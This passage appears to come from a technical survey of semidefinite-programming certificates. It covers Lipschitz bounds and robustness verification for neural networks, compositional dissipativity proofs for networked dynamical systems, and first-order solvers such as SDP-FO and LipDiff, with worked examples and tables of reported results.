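| 50 | – | 82.5 | over 900 | 0.089 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 100 | – | 157 | – | 0.136 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

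ECLipsE's running time grows roughly in proportion to depth, as the estimate predicts, but it grows faster with width. With 50 layers, ECLipsE took 388 seconds at 150 neurons per layer and 1,387 seconds at 200. At 300, it exceeded the time limit, which had been raised to 30 minutes. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at 1,000 neurons per layer.

These methods also improve less on the product bound as these networks get wider. With 50 layers, ECLipsE's bound is 38 percent of the product bound at 20 neurons per layer and 77 percent at 200. ECLipsE-Fast's bound is 91 percent of the product bound at the same depth and 1,000 neurons per layer. The weights were random and rescaled to have norms between 0.4 and 1.8, so these percentages may not hold for trained networks.

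Xu and Sivaranjani also report much smaller bounds from CPLip, an earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet whose running time grows very rapidly with depth. Those figures look wrong. CPLip ignores biases, so for one hidden layer its bound cannot validly be smaller than the worst case over independent activation slopes. Wang and colleagues proved that LipSDP's bound is at most about 1.25 times this worst case, yet the reported LipSDP-Neuron bounds are up to 1.8 times CPLip's. On every network, CPLip's figure is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's, which suggests a missing factor of two.

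### Cutting the network into pieces

Fazlyab and colleagues cut their 500-layer network into subnetworks and multiplied their Lipschitz bounds. Each cut replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest ball that contains it. Cutting after every layer again gives a product of one bound per layer. The losses from the cuts also multiply, so if each of 99 cuts raises the bound by 5 percent, the final bound is about 125 times as large.

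The loss was much smaller on random networks. With 50 layers of 150 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani found that LipSDP-Neuron, applied to the network split into pieces, gave 0.758 times the product bound in 451 seconds. ECLipsE gave 0.744 in 388 seconds without splitting the network. LipSDP-Layer with splitting gave 0.873 in 93 seconds, and ECLipsE-Fast gave a slightly tighter 0.868 in 0.39 seconds.

### Convolutional layers

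A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image or signal. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest writing it as a fully connected layer with a very large, mostly zero weight matrix and then running ECLipsE. However, a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image has 65,536 neurons, so storing $M_k$ alone takes 34 gigabytes.

*Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2023) avoids this by treating the filter as a dynamical system that moves along the signal. A filter of width 3 needs only the current input and the two before it:

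$$y_t = K_0u_t + K_1u_{t-1} + K_2u_{t-2} .$$

The layer's state consists of the two earlier inputs, which is 32 numbers with 16 channels. The layer's condition becomes an LMI like the one in the KYP lemma, with a Lyapunov matrix for the state. This LMI has 64 rows, with 32 for the state, 16 for the inputs and 16 for the outputs. It is the same for any signal length, whereas the written-out layer would have 16,000 neurons for a signal with 1,000 positions.

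The tradeoff is that the method passes on one small matrix that applies at every position, so it cannot represent how changes at different positions are related. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli et al., 2024) later extended the approach to two-dimensional convolutions and also works through the network layer by layer.

### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

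Kuang and colleagues question how much the SDP itself contributes. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, one can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and multiply its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ without changing the network's function. This rescaling changes the product bound, though, and a bad choice of scales can make it arbitrarily large. The LipSDP-Neuron bound stays the same because its multipliers compensate for the scales.

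A much simpler program can therefore search for the scales that give the lowest product bound. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieves 54 percent of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues say the remaining difference almost disappears in other cases, such as when the network is trained with an adaptive optimizer, but they give no figures.

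The best rescaled product bound equals the bound the SDP would give if it used only the fact that slopes lie between −1 and 1. On the small network, rescaling therefore gives the bound of 3 found earlier. On the MNIST network, the fact that ReLU never decreases accounts for most of the drop in the bound from 21.94 to 17.88. This drop enlarges every certified radius by 23 percent.

The comparison of times is less informative because Kuang and colleagues solved ECLipsE's SDPs with SCS, a first-order solver, at a very strict tolerance of $10^{-9}$. Xu and Sivaranjani's own program took 7.8 seconds on a random five-layer network of the same width, although on a different machine. ECLipsE-Fast, which also uses the fact that ReLU never decreases, took 0.016 seconds on that network. It gave a bound of 18.79 for the MNIST network of the same shape that Xu and Sivaranjani trained. ECLipsE-Fast's formulas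 are therefore a stronger alternative to the small SDPs than the rescaled product bound is. One could also rescale a network before applying ECLipsE-Fast, because both steps are valid for any weights.

### What biases can hide

A second objection by Kuang and colleagues concerns the biases, which every method in this section so far ignores. They construct networks where this matters a great deal. For an even number $d$ of hidden neurons, take

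$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_i) .$$

If every $b_i$ is 1, the terms cancel and $f$ is zero everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with a negative sign are active between −1 and 1, so the slope there is $-d/2$. The weights are the same in both cases, so a certificate that does not use the biases cannot give a bound below $d/2$ for the zero function. The product bound is $d$ in both cases.

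The tanh construction sums $d/2$ copies of $\tanh x - \tanh(x+t)$. The sum is zero for all $x$ when $t = 0$, and its slope is at least $0.58 \cdot d/2$ at some $x$ when $t = 1$. For sine activations, neighbouring terms $\sin(x + i\pi)$ cancel, but all the terms add up when the biases are zero.

Kuang and colleagues describe the looseness as growing with width for ReLU and tanh and as infinite for sine. But the true constant is zero in all three examples, so the ratio is infinite in each, and what grows with width is the difference. A staircase gives a finite ratio:

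$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \dots$$

The slope of a staircase function with $d$ neurons alternates between 1 and 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but no certificate that ignores biases can give a bound below $d/2$. The gap grows with depth. A chain of ten staircases with ten neurons each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, while any bound that ignores biases is at least $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million.

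These examples show how conservative the certificates can be, but they may be much less conservative for trained networks. Ignoring biases did not loosen the bound on the 16-neuron MNIST network that Wang and colleagues tested. There is no comparable measurement for deep trained networks because it would require computing their true Lipschitz constants, the hard problem that the certificates are meant to avoid.

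### Bounds for one region of inputs

Biases become useful once the certificate covers only a limited region. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius $r$ around a chosen input. They first run the network at the centre to get the input $v_j$ of each neuron there. The matrix $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$ already gives a Lipschitz bound $L_j$ on the input of each neuron $j$ in layer $k$, because its $j$-th diagonal entry is $L_j^2$. Throughout the ball, that input therefore stays between $v_j - rL_j$ and $v_j + rL_j$.

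This range limits the neuron's slope to an interval from $\alpha_j$ to $\beta_j$. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope exactly 1, one whose input stays negative has slope 0, and only those that might switch keep the full interval from 0 to 1. With $p$ and $q$ again for the changes in a neuron's input and output, the quadratic constraint becomes

$$(q - \alpha_jp)(\beta_jp - q) \ge 0 .$$

The program then chooses the layer's multipliers and moves to the next layer. The first layer's ranges are valid because they require no slope information, and each layer's ranges justify the slopes used for the next. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope intervals never worsen the optimum of the full SDP, but the result does not automatically extend to multipliers chosen one layer at a time.

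Neurons with fixed slopes cause a numerical difficulty because their best multipliers are unbounded. The program first solves for the other neurons' multipliers, then gives those of the fixed-slope neurons a moderate value. It then checks the LMI and uses simpler multipliers if the solver's answer fails. A version that uses only formulas replaces a positive lower slope limit with zero, so it can use the fact that a ReLU is always off, but not that it is always on.

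If no ReLU can switch anywhere in the ball, the network is linear there, so the program merges the layers into one matrix and the bound is exact. In the experiments by Xu and Sivaranjani, the bounds approached the norm of the network's derivative at the centre when the region was small enough.

A staircase with 100 neurons shows how the benefit depends on the radius. The ball is centred at 50.5, where the slope is 1. The table gives the smallest bound that any method can prove using the slope intervals if it treats the neurons as independent.

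| Radius | Smallest provable bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 21 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 |

The bound grows with the number of thresholds inside the ball, and at radius 50 the local method no longer has an advantage. In Kuang and colleagues' first ReLU example, all the thresholds are at −1, so the bound around the input 0 jumps from exactly zero for any radius below 1 to at least $d/2$ for any larger radius. It becomes this large because the slope intervals do not encode that all the neurons switch together.

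## Certificates for interconnected systems from their parts

The layer-by-layer recursion works because signals in a feed-forward network travel in one direction. Power grids, vehicle fleets and biochemical networks contain feedback loops, so the recursion has no first part to start from. For these systems, control engineers prove an inequality about each part and then use one much smaller LMI to check that the inequalities combine into a bound on the whole system.

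### Storage functions and supply rates

A force $u$ pushes a body of mass $m$ against friction, and the body moves at velocity $y$, so $m\dot y = -cy + u$. Its kinetic energy $V = \tfrac12my^2$ changes at the rate

$$\dot V = uy - cy^2 .$$

The energy therefore never grows faster than $uy$, the power that the force supplies.

Dissipativity generalizes this to systems without physical energy. A storage function $V(x)$ is a nonnegative function of the state with $V(0)=0$, and a supply rate $r(u,y)$ is a function of the input and output. A system is dissipative with respect to $r$ if some storage function satisfies $\dot V \le r(u,y)$ for every state and input. Passivity is the case $r = uy$. Choosing $r = \gamma^2u^2 - y^2$ bounds the gain by $\gamma$, because the total supply to a system that starts at rest is nonnegative.

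One system usually satisfies many such inequalities. For the body, $uy - cy^2$ is at most $\tfrac12(u^2/c - cy^2)$, so its gain is at most $1/c$. This gain bound is weaker than the original inequality because it doesn't depend on whether the force and the velocity point the same way.

### Adding the inequalities

Suppose the body is now attached to a spring of stiffness $k$. The spring's input is the velocity $y$, its output is a force $F$, and its stored energy $F^2/(2k)$ changes at the rate $Fy$. The force on the body is $-F$, so the body's energy changes at the rate $-Fy - cy^2$. The $Fy$ terms cancel in the sum, so the total energy changes at the rate $-cy^2$ and never increases. A proof based on gains would fail because a constant velocity makes the spring force grow without limit, which means the spring's gain is infinite.

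Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, state the general theorem. Let $N$ subsystems have inputs $u_i$ and outputs $y_i$, and let a matrix $M$ give all these inputs and the network's output $e$ as linear functions of the outputs $y_i$ and an outside disturbance $d$. Each subsystem is dissipative with respect to a quadratic supply rate with matrix $X_i$. To prove that the network's gain is at most $g$, it is enough that

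$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \begin{bmatrix} u_i \\ y_i \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} X_i \begin{bmatrix} u_i \\ y_i \end{bmatrix} \;\le\; g^2\|d\|^2 - \|e\|^2 \quad\text{for all } y \text{ and } d .$$

Adding the subsystems' inequalities then gives $\dot V \le g^2\|d\|^2 - \|e\|^2$ for $V = V_1 + \dots + V_N$. Since $M$ determines $u$ and $e$, the condition is an LMI in the matrices $X_i$, with one row for each component of $y$ and $d$. It does not contain the subsystems' states.

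The table counts the unknowns for linear subsystems with ten states, one input and one output each.

| Subsystems | Joint Lyapunov matrix | All separate storage functions | Supply rates in the network LMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,050 | 550 | 30 |
| 100 | 500,500 | 5,500 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 50,005,000 | 55,000 | 3,000 |

The storage functions also split into separate problems with 55 unknowns each, so no solver ever has to handle all of them at once.

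The method saves computation by leaving out every entry of the Lyapunov matrix that links two subsystems. Meissen and colleagues prove that, for linear subsystems, this omission is the only source of added conservatism. Under mild conditions on $M$, suitable supply rates exist exactly when the network has a separable quadratic storage function, meaning a sum of one quadratic function per subsystem. *On Structured Lyapunov Functions and Dissipativity in Interconnected LTI Systems* (2019) proves a related result for linear systems connected without cycles. In such systems, each supply function can belong to a single link, and the functions cancel across the network as the power between the body and the spring does.

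### A ring of subsystems

The choice of supply rate can matter more than computing power. Suppose the subsystems form a ring in which each receives its predecessor's output and the first receives the last one's output with its sign reversed. Each subsystem is output strictly passive:

$$\dot V_i \le -y_i^2 + \gamma_iu_iy_i .$$

The filter $\gamma_i/(\tau_is+1)$ is an example, with $V_i = \tfrac12\tau_iy_i^2$. This inequality implies that the gain is at most $\gamma_i$. The small-gain test uses only these gains and proves stability if their product is below 1.

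For three subsystems with the same $\gamma$, adding the passivity inequalities gives

$$\dot V \le -\|y\|^2 + \gamma\,(y_1y_2 + y_2y_3 - y_1y_3) .$$

The bracket is at most $\tfrac12\|y\|^2$, because the difference equals $\tfrac12(y_1 - y_2 + y_3)^2$. The right side is therefore negative for any $\gamma$ below 2, which allows a gain product of up to 8. The small-gain limit of 1 cannot be raised, because three filters with the same gains but positive feedback become unstable at that limit. A different supply rate raises the limit eightfold in a few lines of algebra, but a faster solver would not raise it.

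Arcak (2005), in *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems*, proves the general result. Positive weights $d_i$ that make $d_1V_1 + \dots + d_NV_N$ a valid Lyapunov function for this ring exist exactly when

$$\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_N < \sec(\pi/N)^N .$$

This is the secant criterion, which biologists first used to study feedback in the regulation of enzymes.

| Subsystems in the ring | Small-gain limit | Secant limit |
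|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.05 |

The advantage shrinks in longer rings because each subsystem adds phase lag, and with enough lag the reversed signal returns in step with the original. *The Singular Angle of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) also points out that a subsystem's gain can be smaller than its passivity constant $\gamma_i$. The small-gain test can then be the better one. *A Generalisation of the Secant Criterion* (2023) gives a condition for linear rings that includes both tests as special cases.

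For nonlinear subsystems, the inequality has to hold everywhere. *A Passivity-Based Stability Criterion for a Class of Interconnected Systems* (Arcak and Sontag, 2007) gives an example with three states in which the feedback has slope 7.5 at the equilibrium. This is below 8, so small disturbances die out, but in simulation a larger one causes a permanent oscillation. The feedback is steeper than 8 away from the equilibrium, so the example correctly fails the global version of the criterion. The paper also extends the criterion from rings to general graphs by keeping the sign of every link, and applies it to a cascade of signalling proteins in cells.

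### Searching for the right supply rates

In a large network, nobody may know beforehand which supply rates will work. Meissen and colleagues search for them with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits one optimization problem into smaller ones and makes their answers agree. Each round has three steps:

1. Every subsystem receives a proposed supply rate $Z_i$. A small local program finds the supply rate $X_i$ closest to the proposal, after a correction from earlier rounds, for which the subsystem really is dissipative.
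2. If the matrices $X_i$ together satisfy the network LMI, the proof is complete. If not, a global program finds the closest matrices $Z_i$ that do satisfy it.
3. The remaining difference $X_i - Z_i$ enters the correction for the next round, so persistent disagreements have more influence.

The local programs can run in parallel, and the global program needs only $M$ and the supply rates. If suitable supply rates exist, the method converges to them, but it may not reach them in finitely many iterations.

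In the first experiment, Meissen and colleagues connected 50 lightly damped oscillators so that passivity would prove stability, as it does for the body and the spring. The oscillators' gains are at least 5, too large for a small-gain proof. The search started with no information about passivity and certified all 100 random networks in at most 65 rounds.

The second experiment used 200 networks, each with 100 nonlinear subsystems of two states, and the local programs looked for polynomial storage functions of degree four. ADMM proved a gain bound of 1 for every network, within 15 rounds in 90 percent of cases. A direct search for a separable storage function became intractable beyond 16 subsystems with polynomial dynamics, or beyond 6 when the dynamics were ratios of polynomials, whereas ADMM handled 200 such subsystems. But Meissen and colleagues built the test networks to guarantee that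 a proof existed, so the success rate does not measure how often the method would certify an arbitrary stable network.

A line of 20 vehicles gives a better idea of the conservatism. Each vehicle adjusts its speed according to its distance from its neighbours, using an unknown increasing function. These functions determine the final spacing, so the equilibrium is also unknown, and the inequalities must hold around every possible equilibrium, a property called equilibrium-independent dissipativity. The search gave an upper bound of 0.71 on the gain from a force on the last vehicle to the speed of the first. By trying linear spacing functions, Meissen and colleagues found a case with a gain of 0.49, so the bound is at most 45 percent too high.

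The vehicle problem initially converged very slowly. The local conditions required certain entries of the supply rates to be zero or positive, while the network condition required them to be zero or negative. Only zero satisfied both, so the feasible set had no interior, and the alternating steps kept overshooting on either side of zero. Setting those entries to zero by hand solved the problem in a few rounds, but the need to do this can't be seen from any single subsystem's program.

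The book *Networks of Dissipative Systems* (Arcak, Meissen and Packard, 2016) develops the method further, with case studies on biological networks, vehicle fleets and Internet congestion control. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) applies the method to power systems by combining a certificate for each device with one inequality for the grid. Its companion paper applies this approach to modified versions of standard test grids with 9, 39 and 118 buses (the connection points of a power network).

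### Stable networks without a separable storage function

A stable network need not have a separable storage function. Consider

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 3x_1 - 2x_2 .$$

This network is stable, but its first part is unstable when disconnected. At $x_2 = 0$, the function $p_1x_1^2 + p_2x_2^2$ grows at the rate $2p_1x_1^2$, so no positive weights make it decrease along every trajectory. An unstable machine and the controller that stabilizes it must therefore belong to the same subsystem.

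These certificates can also fail for stable networks of stable parts, because they do not use the parts' relative speeds. If a subsystem runs $\tau$ times more slowly, multiplying its storage function by $\tau$ restores the same inequality, so any proof of this kind holds for every combination of speeds. For example, a ring of three filters with time constants 1, 1 and 10 is stable up to a gain product of 24.2, but it has no separable quadratic storage function when the product is 8 or more. A certificate for this ring would also apply to the ring with equal time constants, which loses stability at 8.

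Meissen and colleagues show the same loss in a loop of $1/(s+1)$ and $2/(5s+1)$. The loop's gain from disturbance to output is 0.862, but constant supply rates cannot give a bound below 1. Any constant supply rate that holds for the second part also holds for a slower version of it, so the bound must cover the case where the second part is so slow that it barely responds and the first part's gain of 1 remains. Replacing the supply rates with IQCs built from the filters $1/(s+2)^k$, with $k$ up to 3, lowers the bound to 0.863.

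The filters make the network condition larger because it now includes a Lyapunov matrix for their states. With 30 subsystems and five filters for each input and output, this matrix has 300 rows and the condition has 47,490 unknowns. A general-purpose interior-point solver would need about 18 gigabytes to store its linear system. The subsystems' own states still add no unknowns, so the subsystems can be large.

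### Keeping the connections explicit

Another way to exploit a sparse network leaves the IQC analysis exactly as accurate as before. The usual analysis eliminates the signals between subsystems and describes the network as one plant. Even if each subsystem has only a few neighbours, a disturbance in one can eventually affect all the others, so the plant's matrix has few zeros. Andersen, Hansson and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Robust Stability Analysis of Interconnected Uncertain Systems*, keep these signals as variables and express the connections $u = My$ as a quadratic constraint:

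$$-x\,\|u - My\|^2 \ge 0, \qquad x > 0 .$$

They prove that the new LMI has a solution exactly when the original one does, and that a single number $x$ is enough for the whole network. For a chain of $N$ subsystems with one uncertain gain each, the matrix grows from $N$ rows to $3N-2$, but it is sparse, and the chordal theorem splits it into $2N-2$ blocks with at most four rows each.

This method checks one frequency at a time because the KYP lemma, which covers all frequencies at once, introduces a Lyapunov matrix that would fill in the zeros that make the problem sparse. A proof still needs to cover the frequencies between the grid points.

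Andersen, Khoshfetrat Pakazad and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Sparsely Interconnected Uncertain Systems*, timed the two versions on a network of 500 subsystems. The network was a tree in which 478 subsystems had at most five neighbours and only six had more than ten. These are the average times for one frequency:

| Formulation | Solver | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| One combined plant | SDPT3 | 5,640 |
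| One combined plant | SeDuMi | 2,760 |
| Explicit connections | DSDP | 167 |
| Explicit connections | SMCP | 33 |

At 100 frequencies, the fastest solver for each formulation would take about 77 hours on the combined plant and about 55 minutes on the sparse formulation. The sparse formulation needs a solver that exploits its zeros, since SDPT3 and SeDuMi took much longer on it than on the combined plant. On chains, SMCP was the fastest option only beyond about 70 subsystems.

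*Distributed Semidefinite Programming with Application to Large-scale System Analysis* (Khoshfetrat Pakazad, Hansson and colleagues, 2015) spreads this computation over many processors, called agents, so that none needs the data for the whole network. The cliques of the sparse matrix form a tree, and each agent handles part of it. To compute an interior-point step, the agents at the ends of the tree eliminate their private variables and send a summary towards the root. The root solves what remains and sends the result back, which gives exactly the step that a central solver would take.

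Each iteration needs six such passes up and down the tree, for the search directions, step sizes and stopping test. An agent factorizes one matrix per iteration and communicates with its neighbours 12 times. The table gives the worst of ten runs on each network, again at one frequency:

| | Chain of 100 | Network of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Cliques | 198 | 579 |
| Rows in the largest clique | 8 | 261 |
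| Height of the tree | 99 | 35 |
| Iterations | 12 | 14 |
| Successive communication steps | 14,256 | 5,880 |
| Exchanges per agent | 144 | 168 |

The larger network needs fewer successive steps because its tree is shorter. In the chain, a message has to pass through 99 links, and most agents are idle while it does. But the larger network has a clique of 261 rows, so one agent has far more work than most of the others. Methods that use ADMM for the same task generally need many more iterations, and every agent has to solve a complete SDP in each iteration.

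### Conditions for one node at a time

Some criteria avoid a network-wide program altogether. Suppose subsystem $i$ has frequency response $h_i$, and a fixed matrix $\Gamma$ connects the subsystems, so $u = \Gamma y$. An oscillation that sustains itself must satisfy $y_i/h_i = (\Gamma y)_i$ for every $i$. Multiplying by the conjugate of $y_i$, summing and dividing by $\|y\|^2$ gives

$$\frac{\sum_i |y_i|^2/h_i}{\|y\|^2} = \frac{y^*\Gamma y}{\|y\|^2} .$$

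The left side is a weighted average of the numbers $1/h_i$. If $\Gamma$ is normal, meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose, the right side is a weighted average of its eigenvalues. If a line in the complex plane separates all the $1/h_i$ from the eigenvalues and from zero, the two averages cannot be equal. The network is stable if such a line exists at every frequency and each subsystem is stable on its own.

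Once the lines are fixed, the only condition on each node is that its own $1/h_i$ lies on the correct side. For example, if no eigenvalue has a positive real part, the imaginary axis can serve as the line, and each node's response must have a positive real part. A new node can be added without reanalyzing the others, as long as the eigenvalues stay on their side.

Jönsson and Kao (2010) developed a criterion of this type for subsystems that differ from each other. Andersen and colleagues explain that its computation grows only linearly with the number of subsystems, but that it requires a normal interconnection matrix. Lestas and Vinnicombe (2006) allow arbitrary graphs of subsystems with one input and one output, using conditions that involve each subsystem and its neighbours. Both methods restrict the network instead of searching for multipliers, whereas the sparse IQC formulation works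 with any connections but becomes slow if there are many.

### Certificates learned from data

When no model of a subsystem is available, one can try to learn its storage function from data. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* trains neural networks as controllers and as Lyapunov functions that account for each subsystem's inputs. It reuses one function for similar subsystems and extends certificates from small networked systems to larger ones. A low training error does not prove that a certificate is valid, because the inequality it must satisfy could still fail between the training samples.

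A Lipschitz constant can extend an inequality from sampled points to a whole region. Suppose the inequality holds with margin $\mu$ at every sample, no point in the region is farther than $\varepsilon$ from a sample, and the expression in the inequality changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. If $\mu \ge L\varepsilon$, the inequality holds throughout the region. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) uses Lipschitz constants to verify its conditions. Its method learns a storage certificate for each subsystem and combines them into a barrier certificate, a function that separates the unsafe states from those the network can reach. If all subsystems are identical, the method needs only one storage certificate, even for an infinite network.

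This sampling is feasible because it covers one subsystem at a time. With 100 grid points per state, a subsystem with two states needs 10,000 samples, while a joint grid for 100 such subsystems would need $10^{400}$.

Methods differ in the strength of their guarantees. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes earlier dissipativity and small-gain methods whose safety guarantees hold only with a stated confidence, and work from 2024 and 2025 that gives deterministic guarantees for infinite networks. A deterministic guarantee that relies on a Lipschitz constant is valid only if that constant is a true upper bound. A constant estimated from the same finite data may be too small, so the certificate would need an independent bound on the subsystem's dynamics to count as a proof.

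## First-order and low-rank solvers

First-order solvers keep the whole program and solve it less accurately, whereas model reduction, chordal splitting and layer-by-layer elimination shrink the matrices and solve the remaining programs accurately. First-order solvers use only gradients or matrix-vector products, so they need far less memory than interior-point methods. However, their solutions usually violate the matrix constraint slightly, and those that do are not valid proofs until they are corrected.

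### Correcting an inexact answer

The moment relaxation of the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shows how the correction works. It maximizes $\mathrm{tr}(CX)$ with $C = \tfrac14cc^\top$ and $c = (2,-1,1)$, over positive semidefinite matrices $X$ with ones on the diagonal. The maximum is 4, the square of the slope bound 2. Because the diagonal of $X$ is known, any three numbers $\kappa_i$ satisfy

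$$\mathrm{tr}(CX) = \kappa_1+\kappa_2+\kappa_3 - \mathrm{tr}\big((\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-C)X\big) .$$

If $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-C$ is positive semidefinite, the last trace is nonnegative, so the sum of the $\kappa_i$ is an upper bound (weak duality). Setting $\kappa = (2,1,1)$ gives the optimal bound of 4.

Suppose a solver stops early and returns values 5 percent too small, $\kappa = (1.9, 0.95, 0.95)$. They add up to 3.8, which would mean a slope of at most 1.95, but the shifted network has slope 2. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-C$ is −0.067. Since $X$ has trace 3, the last term can raise the total by at most $3 \times 0.067$. Adding this to 3.8 gives a corrected bound of 4.001, or 2.0003 for the slope.

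In general, if no permitted $X$ has a trace above $R$, then

$$\mathrm{tr}(CX) \;\le\; \sum_i\kappa_i + R\,\max\big(0,\,-\lambda_{\min}(\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-C)\big) ,$$

provided the $\kappa_i$ are nonnegative when the diagonal entries are only at most 1. Even $\kappa = 0$ gives a valid slope bound here, 2.12. A solver can therefore minimize the right side directly, with no matrix constraint left, and stop at any time.

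Because of the factor $R$, small violations raise the bound substantially in large networks. If a network has 10,000 neurons with values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, $R$ is 10,001, and a violation of $10^{-4}$ raises the bound by about 1.

### SDP-FO

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) builds the solver SDP-FO on this correction. SDP-FO solves the relaxation from *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). Each program in that relaxation takes one input and one wrong class, and bounds how far the wrong class's score can rise above the correct one's. If the bound is negative, no permitted change to the input can make the network score that class above the correct one.

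Each step needs the eigenvector $v$ for the smallest eigenvalue. The derivative of this eigenvalue with respect to $\kappa_i$ is $v_i^2$, and the derivatives for the other multipliers are just as easy to compute from $v$. If several eigenvectors share the smallest eigenvalue, any of them gives a subgradient, which can be used instead. The Lanczos algorithm approximates $v$ by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors.

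SDP-FO never stores that matrix. The matrix's entries are derivatives of the Lagrangian (the objective plus the weighted constraints), which is built from the network's layers. Automatic differentiation can therefore multiply the matrix by a vector in about twice the time of one forward and backward pass through the network. Memory use grows with the number of neurons times the number of Lanczos iterations. After each step, the solver sets negative multipliers to zero.

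Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on networks that were not trained to be easier to verify. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method verified. The attack column gives the percentage that the network still classified correctly under a gradient-based attack, which is an upper limit on what any method could verify. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 of the brightness range on MNIST and up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

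| Network | Attack | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 1,000 neurons | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, about 10,000 neurons | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 neurons | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 neurons | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

In 2020, the convolutional networks in the last three rows were about ten times larger than any verified before. The largest has 2 million weights. On one P100 graphics processor (GPU), an instance took at most about 15 minutes for the fully connected networks and 3 hours for the convolutional ones.

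Most of the remaining gap on the smallest network came from the relaxation. On ten MNIST images, the exact optimum of the relaxation averaged 0.80 above the score difference the attack reached, and SDP-FO's bound was another 0.10 higher. Tighter precomputed ranges for the neurons helped more than a better solver could have. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, raised the verified share on this network from 83.0 to 91.2 percent.

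On the 20,000-neuron network the gap to the attack is 31 percentage points, and in preliminary experiments it widened further as networks grew. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that the solver could run on much larger networks but would not give useful bounds. No accurate solver can handle these programs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the relaxation and how much from slow convergence.

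SDP-FO can also verify quadratic properties, which a linear program can only approximate. One test used a decoder, a network that turns a short code into an image, to check whether the squared distance between its output and the original digit stays below a threshold when the code changes. SDP-FO verified half of the digits for code changes about 50 times as large as those interval arithmetic could handle.

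### LipDiff

LipSDP's dual moment program has no explicit limit on the trace, so the correction cannot be applied directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, supply one by adding constraints that are already implied. If the input changes by at most 1 in length, the output of neuron $j$ in layer $k$ changes by at most the norm of its incoming weights times the norms of all earlier layers. Let $c_{kj}$ be the square of this number. The trace is then at most $2 + \sum c_{kj}$, and LipSDP becomes

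$$\min\ \ \zeta + \Big(2 + \sum_{k,j}c_{kj}\Big)\max\big(0,\lambda_{\max}(Q)\big) ,$$

where $Q$ is a rearranged LipSDP matrix that should have no positive eigenvalue, and the Lipschitz bound is half the objective. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum is the same as LipSDP's. Their program LipDiff searches for it by gradient descent.

LipDiff's results depend heavily on its starting point. It starts from multipliers that reproduce the product bound, so its best result is never worse than that bound. On a convolutional MNIST network, it reached a bound of 14.76 from this start and 2,201.66 from a random one after the same number of steps.

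These are the bounds for the score of one class:

| Network | Rows in the matrix | Product bound | LipSDP, interior-point | LipDiff | LipDiff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 128 hidden neurons | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 3 min |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |

The interior-point solver ran out of memory at 4,021 rows on a server with 528 gigabytes. LipDiff used 60 gigabytes of GPU memory on the CIFAR-10 network. A version of LipDiff that computed exact eigenvalues at every step reached 13.08 on the convolutional MNIST network, but on CIFAR-10 it had only reached 18.52 at the ten-hour limit, so approximate steps, which take less computation, were the better choice there.

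Wang and colleagues also applied LipDiff to parts of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For the three final fully connected layers, the bound fell from 67.77 to 22.41. For the last three convolutional layers, whose matrix has 140,609 rows, the number fell from 2,886.73 to 2,354.77. The product of the two numbers fell by 73 percent but is still about 53,000, not counting the earlier layers. If the top class led by 10, the guaranteed radius at the input to these layers would be under 0.0002. The convolutional figure also relies on an estimated eigenvalue, so it is not a certificate.

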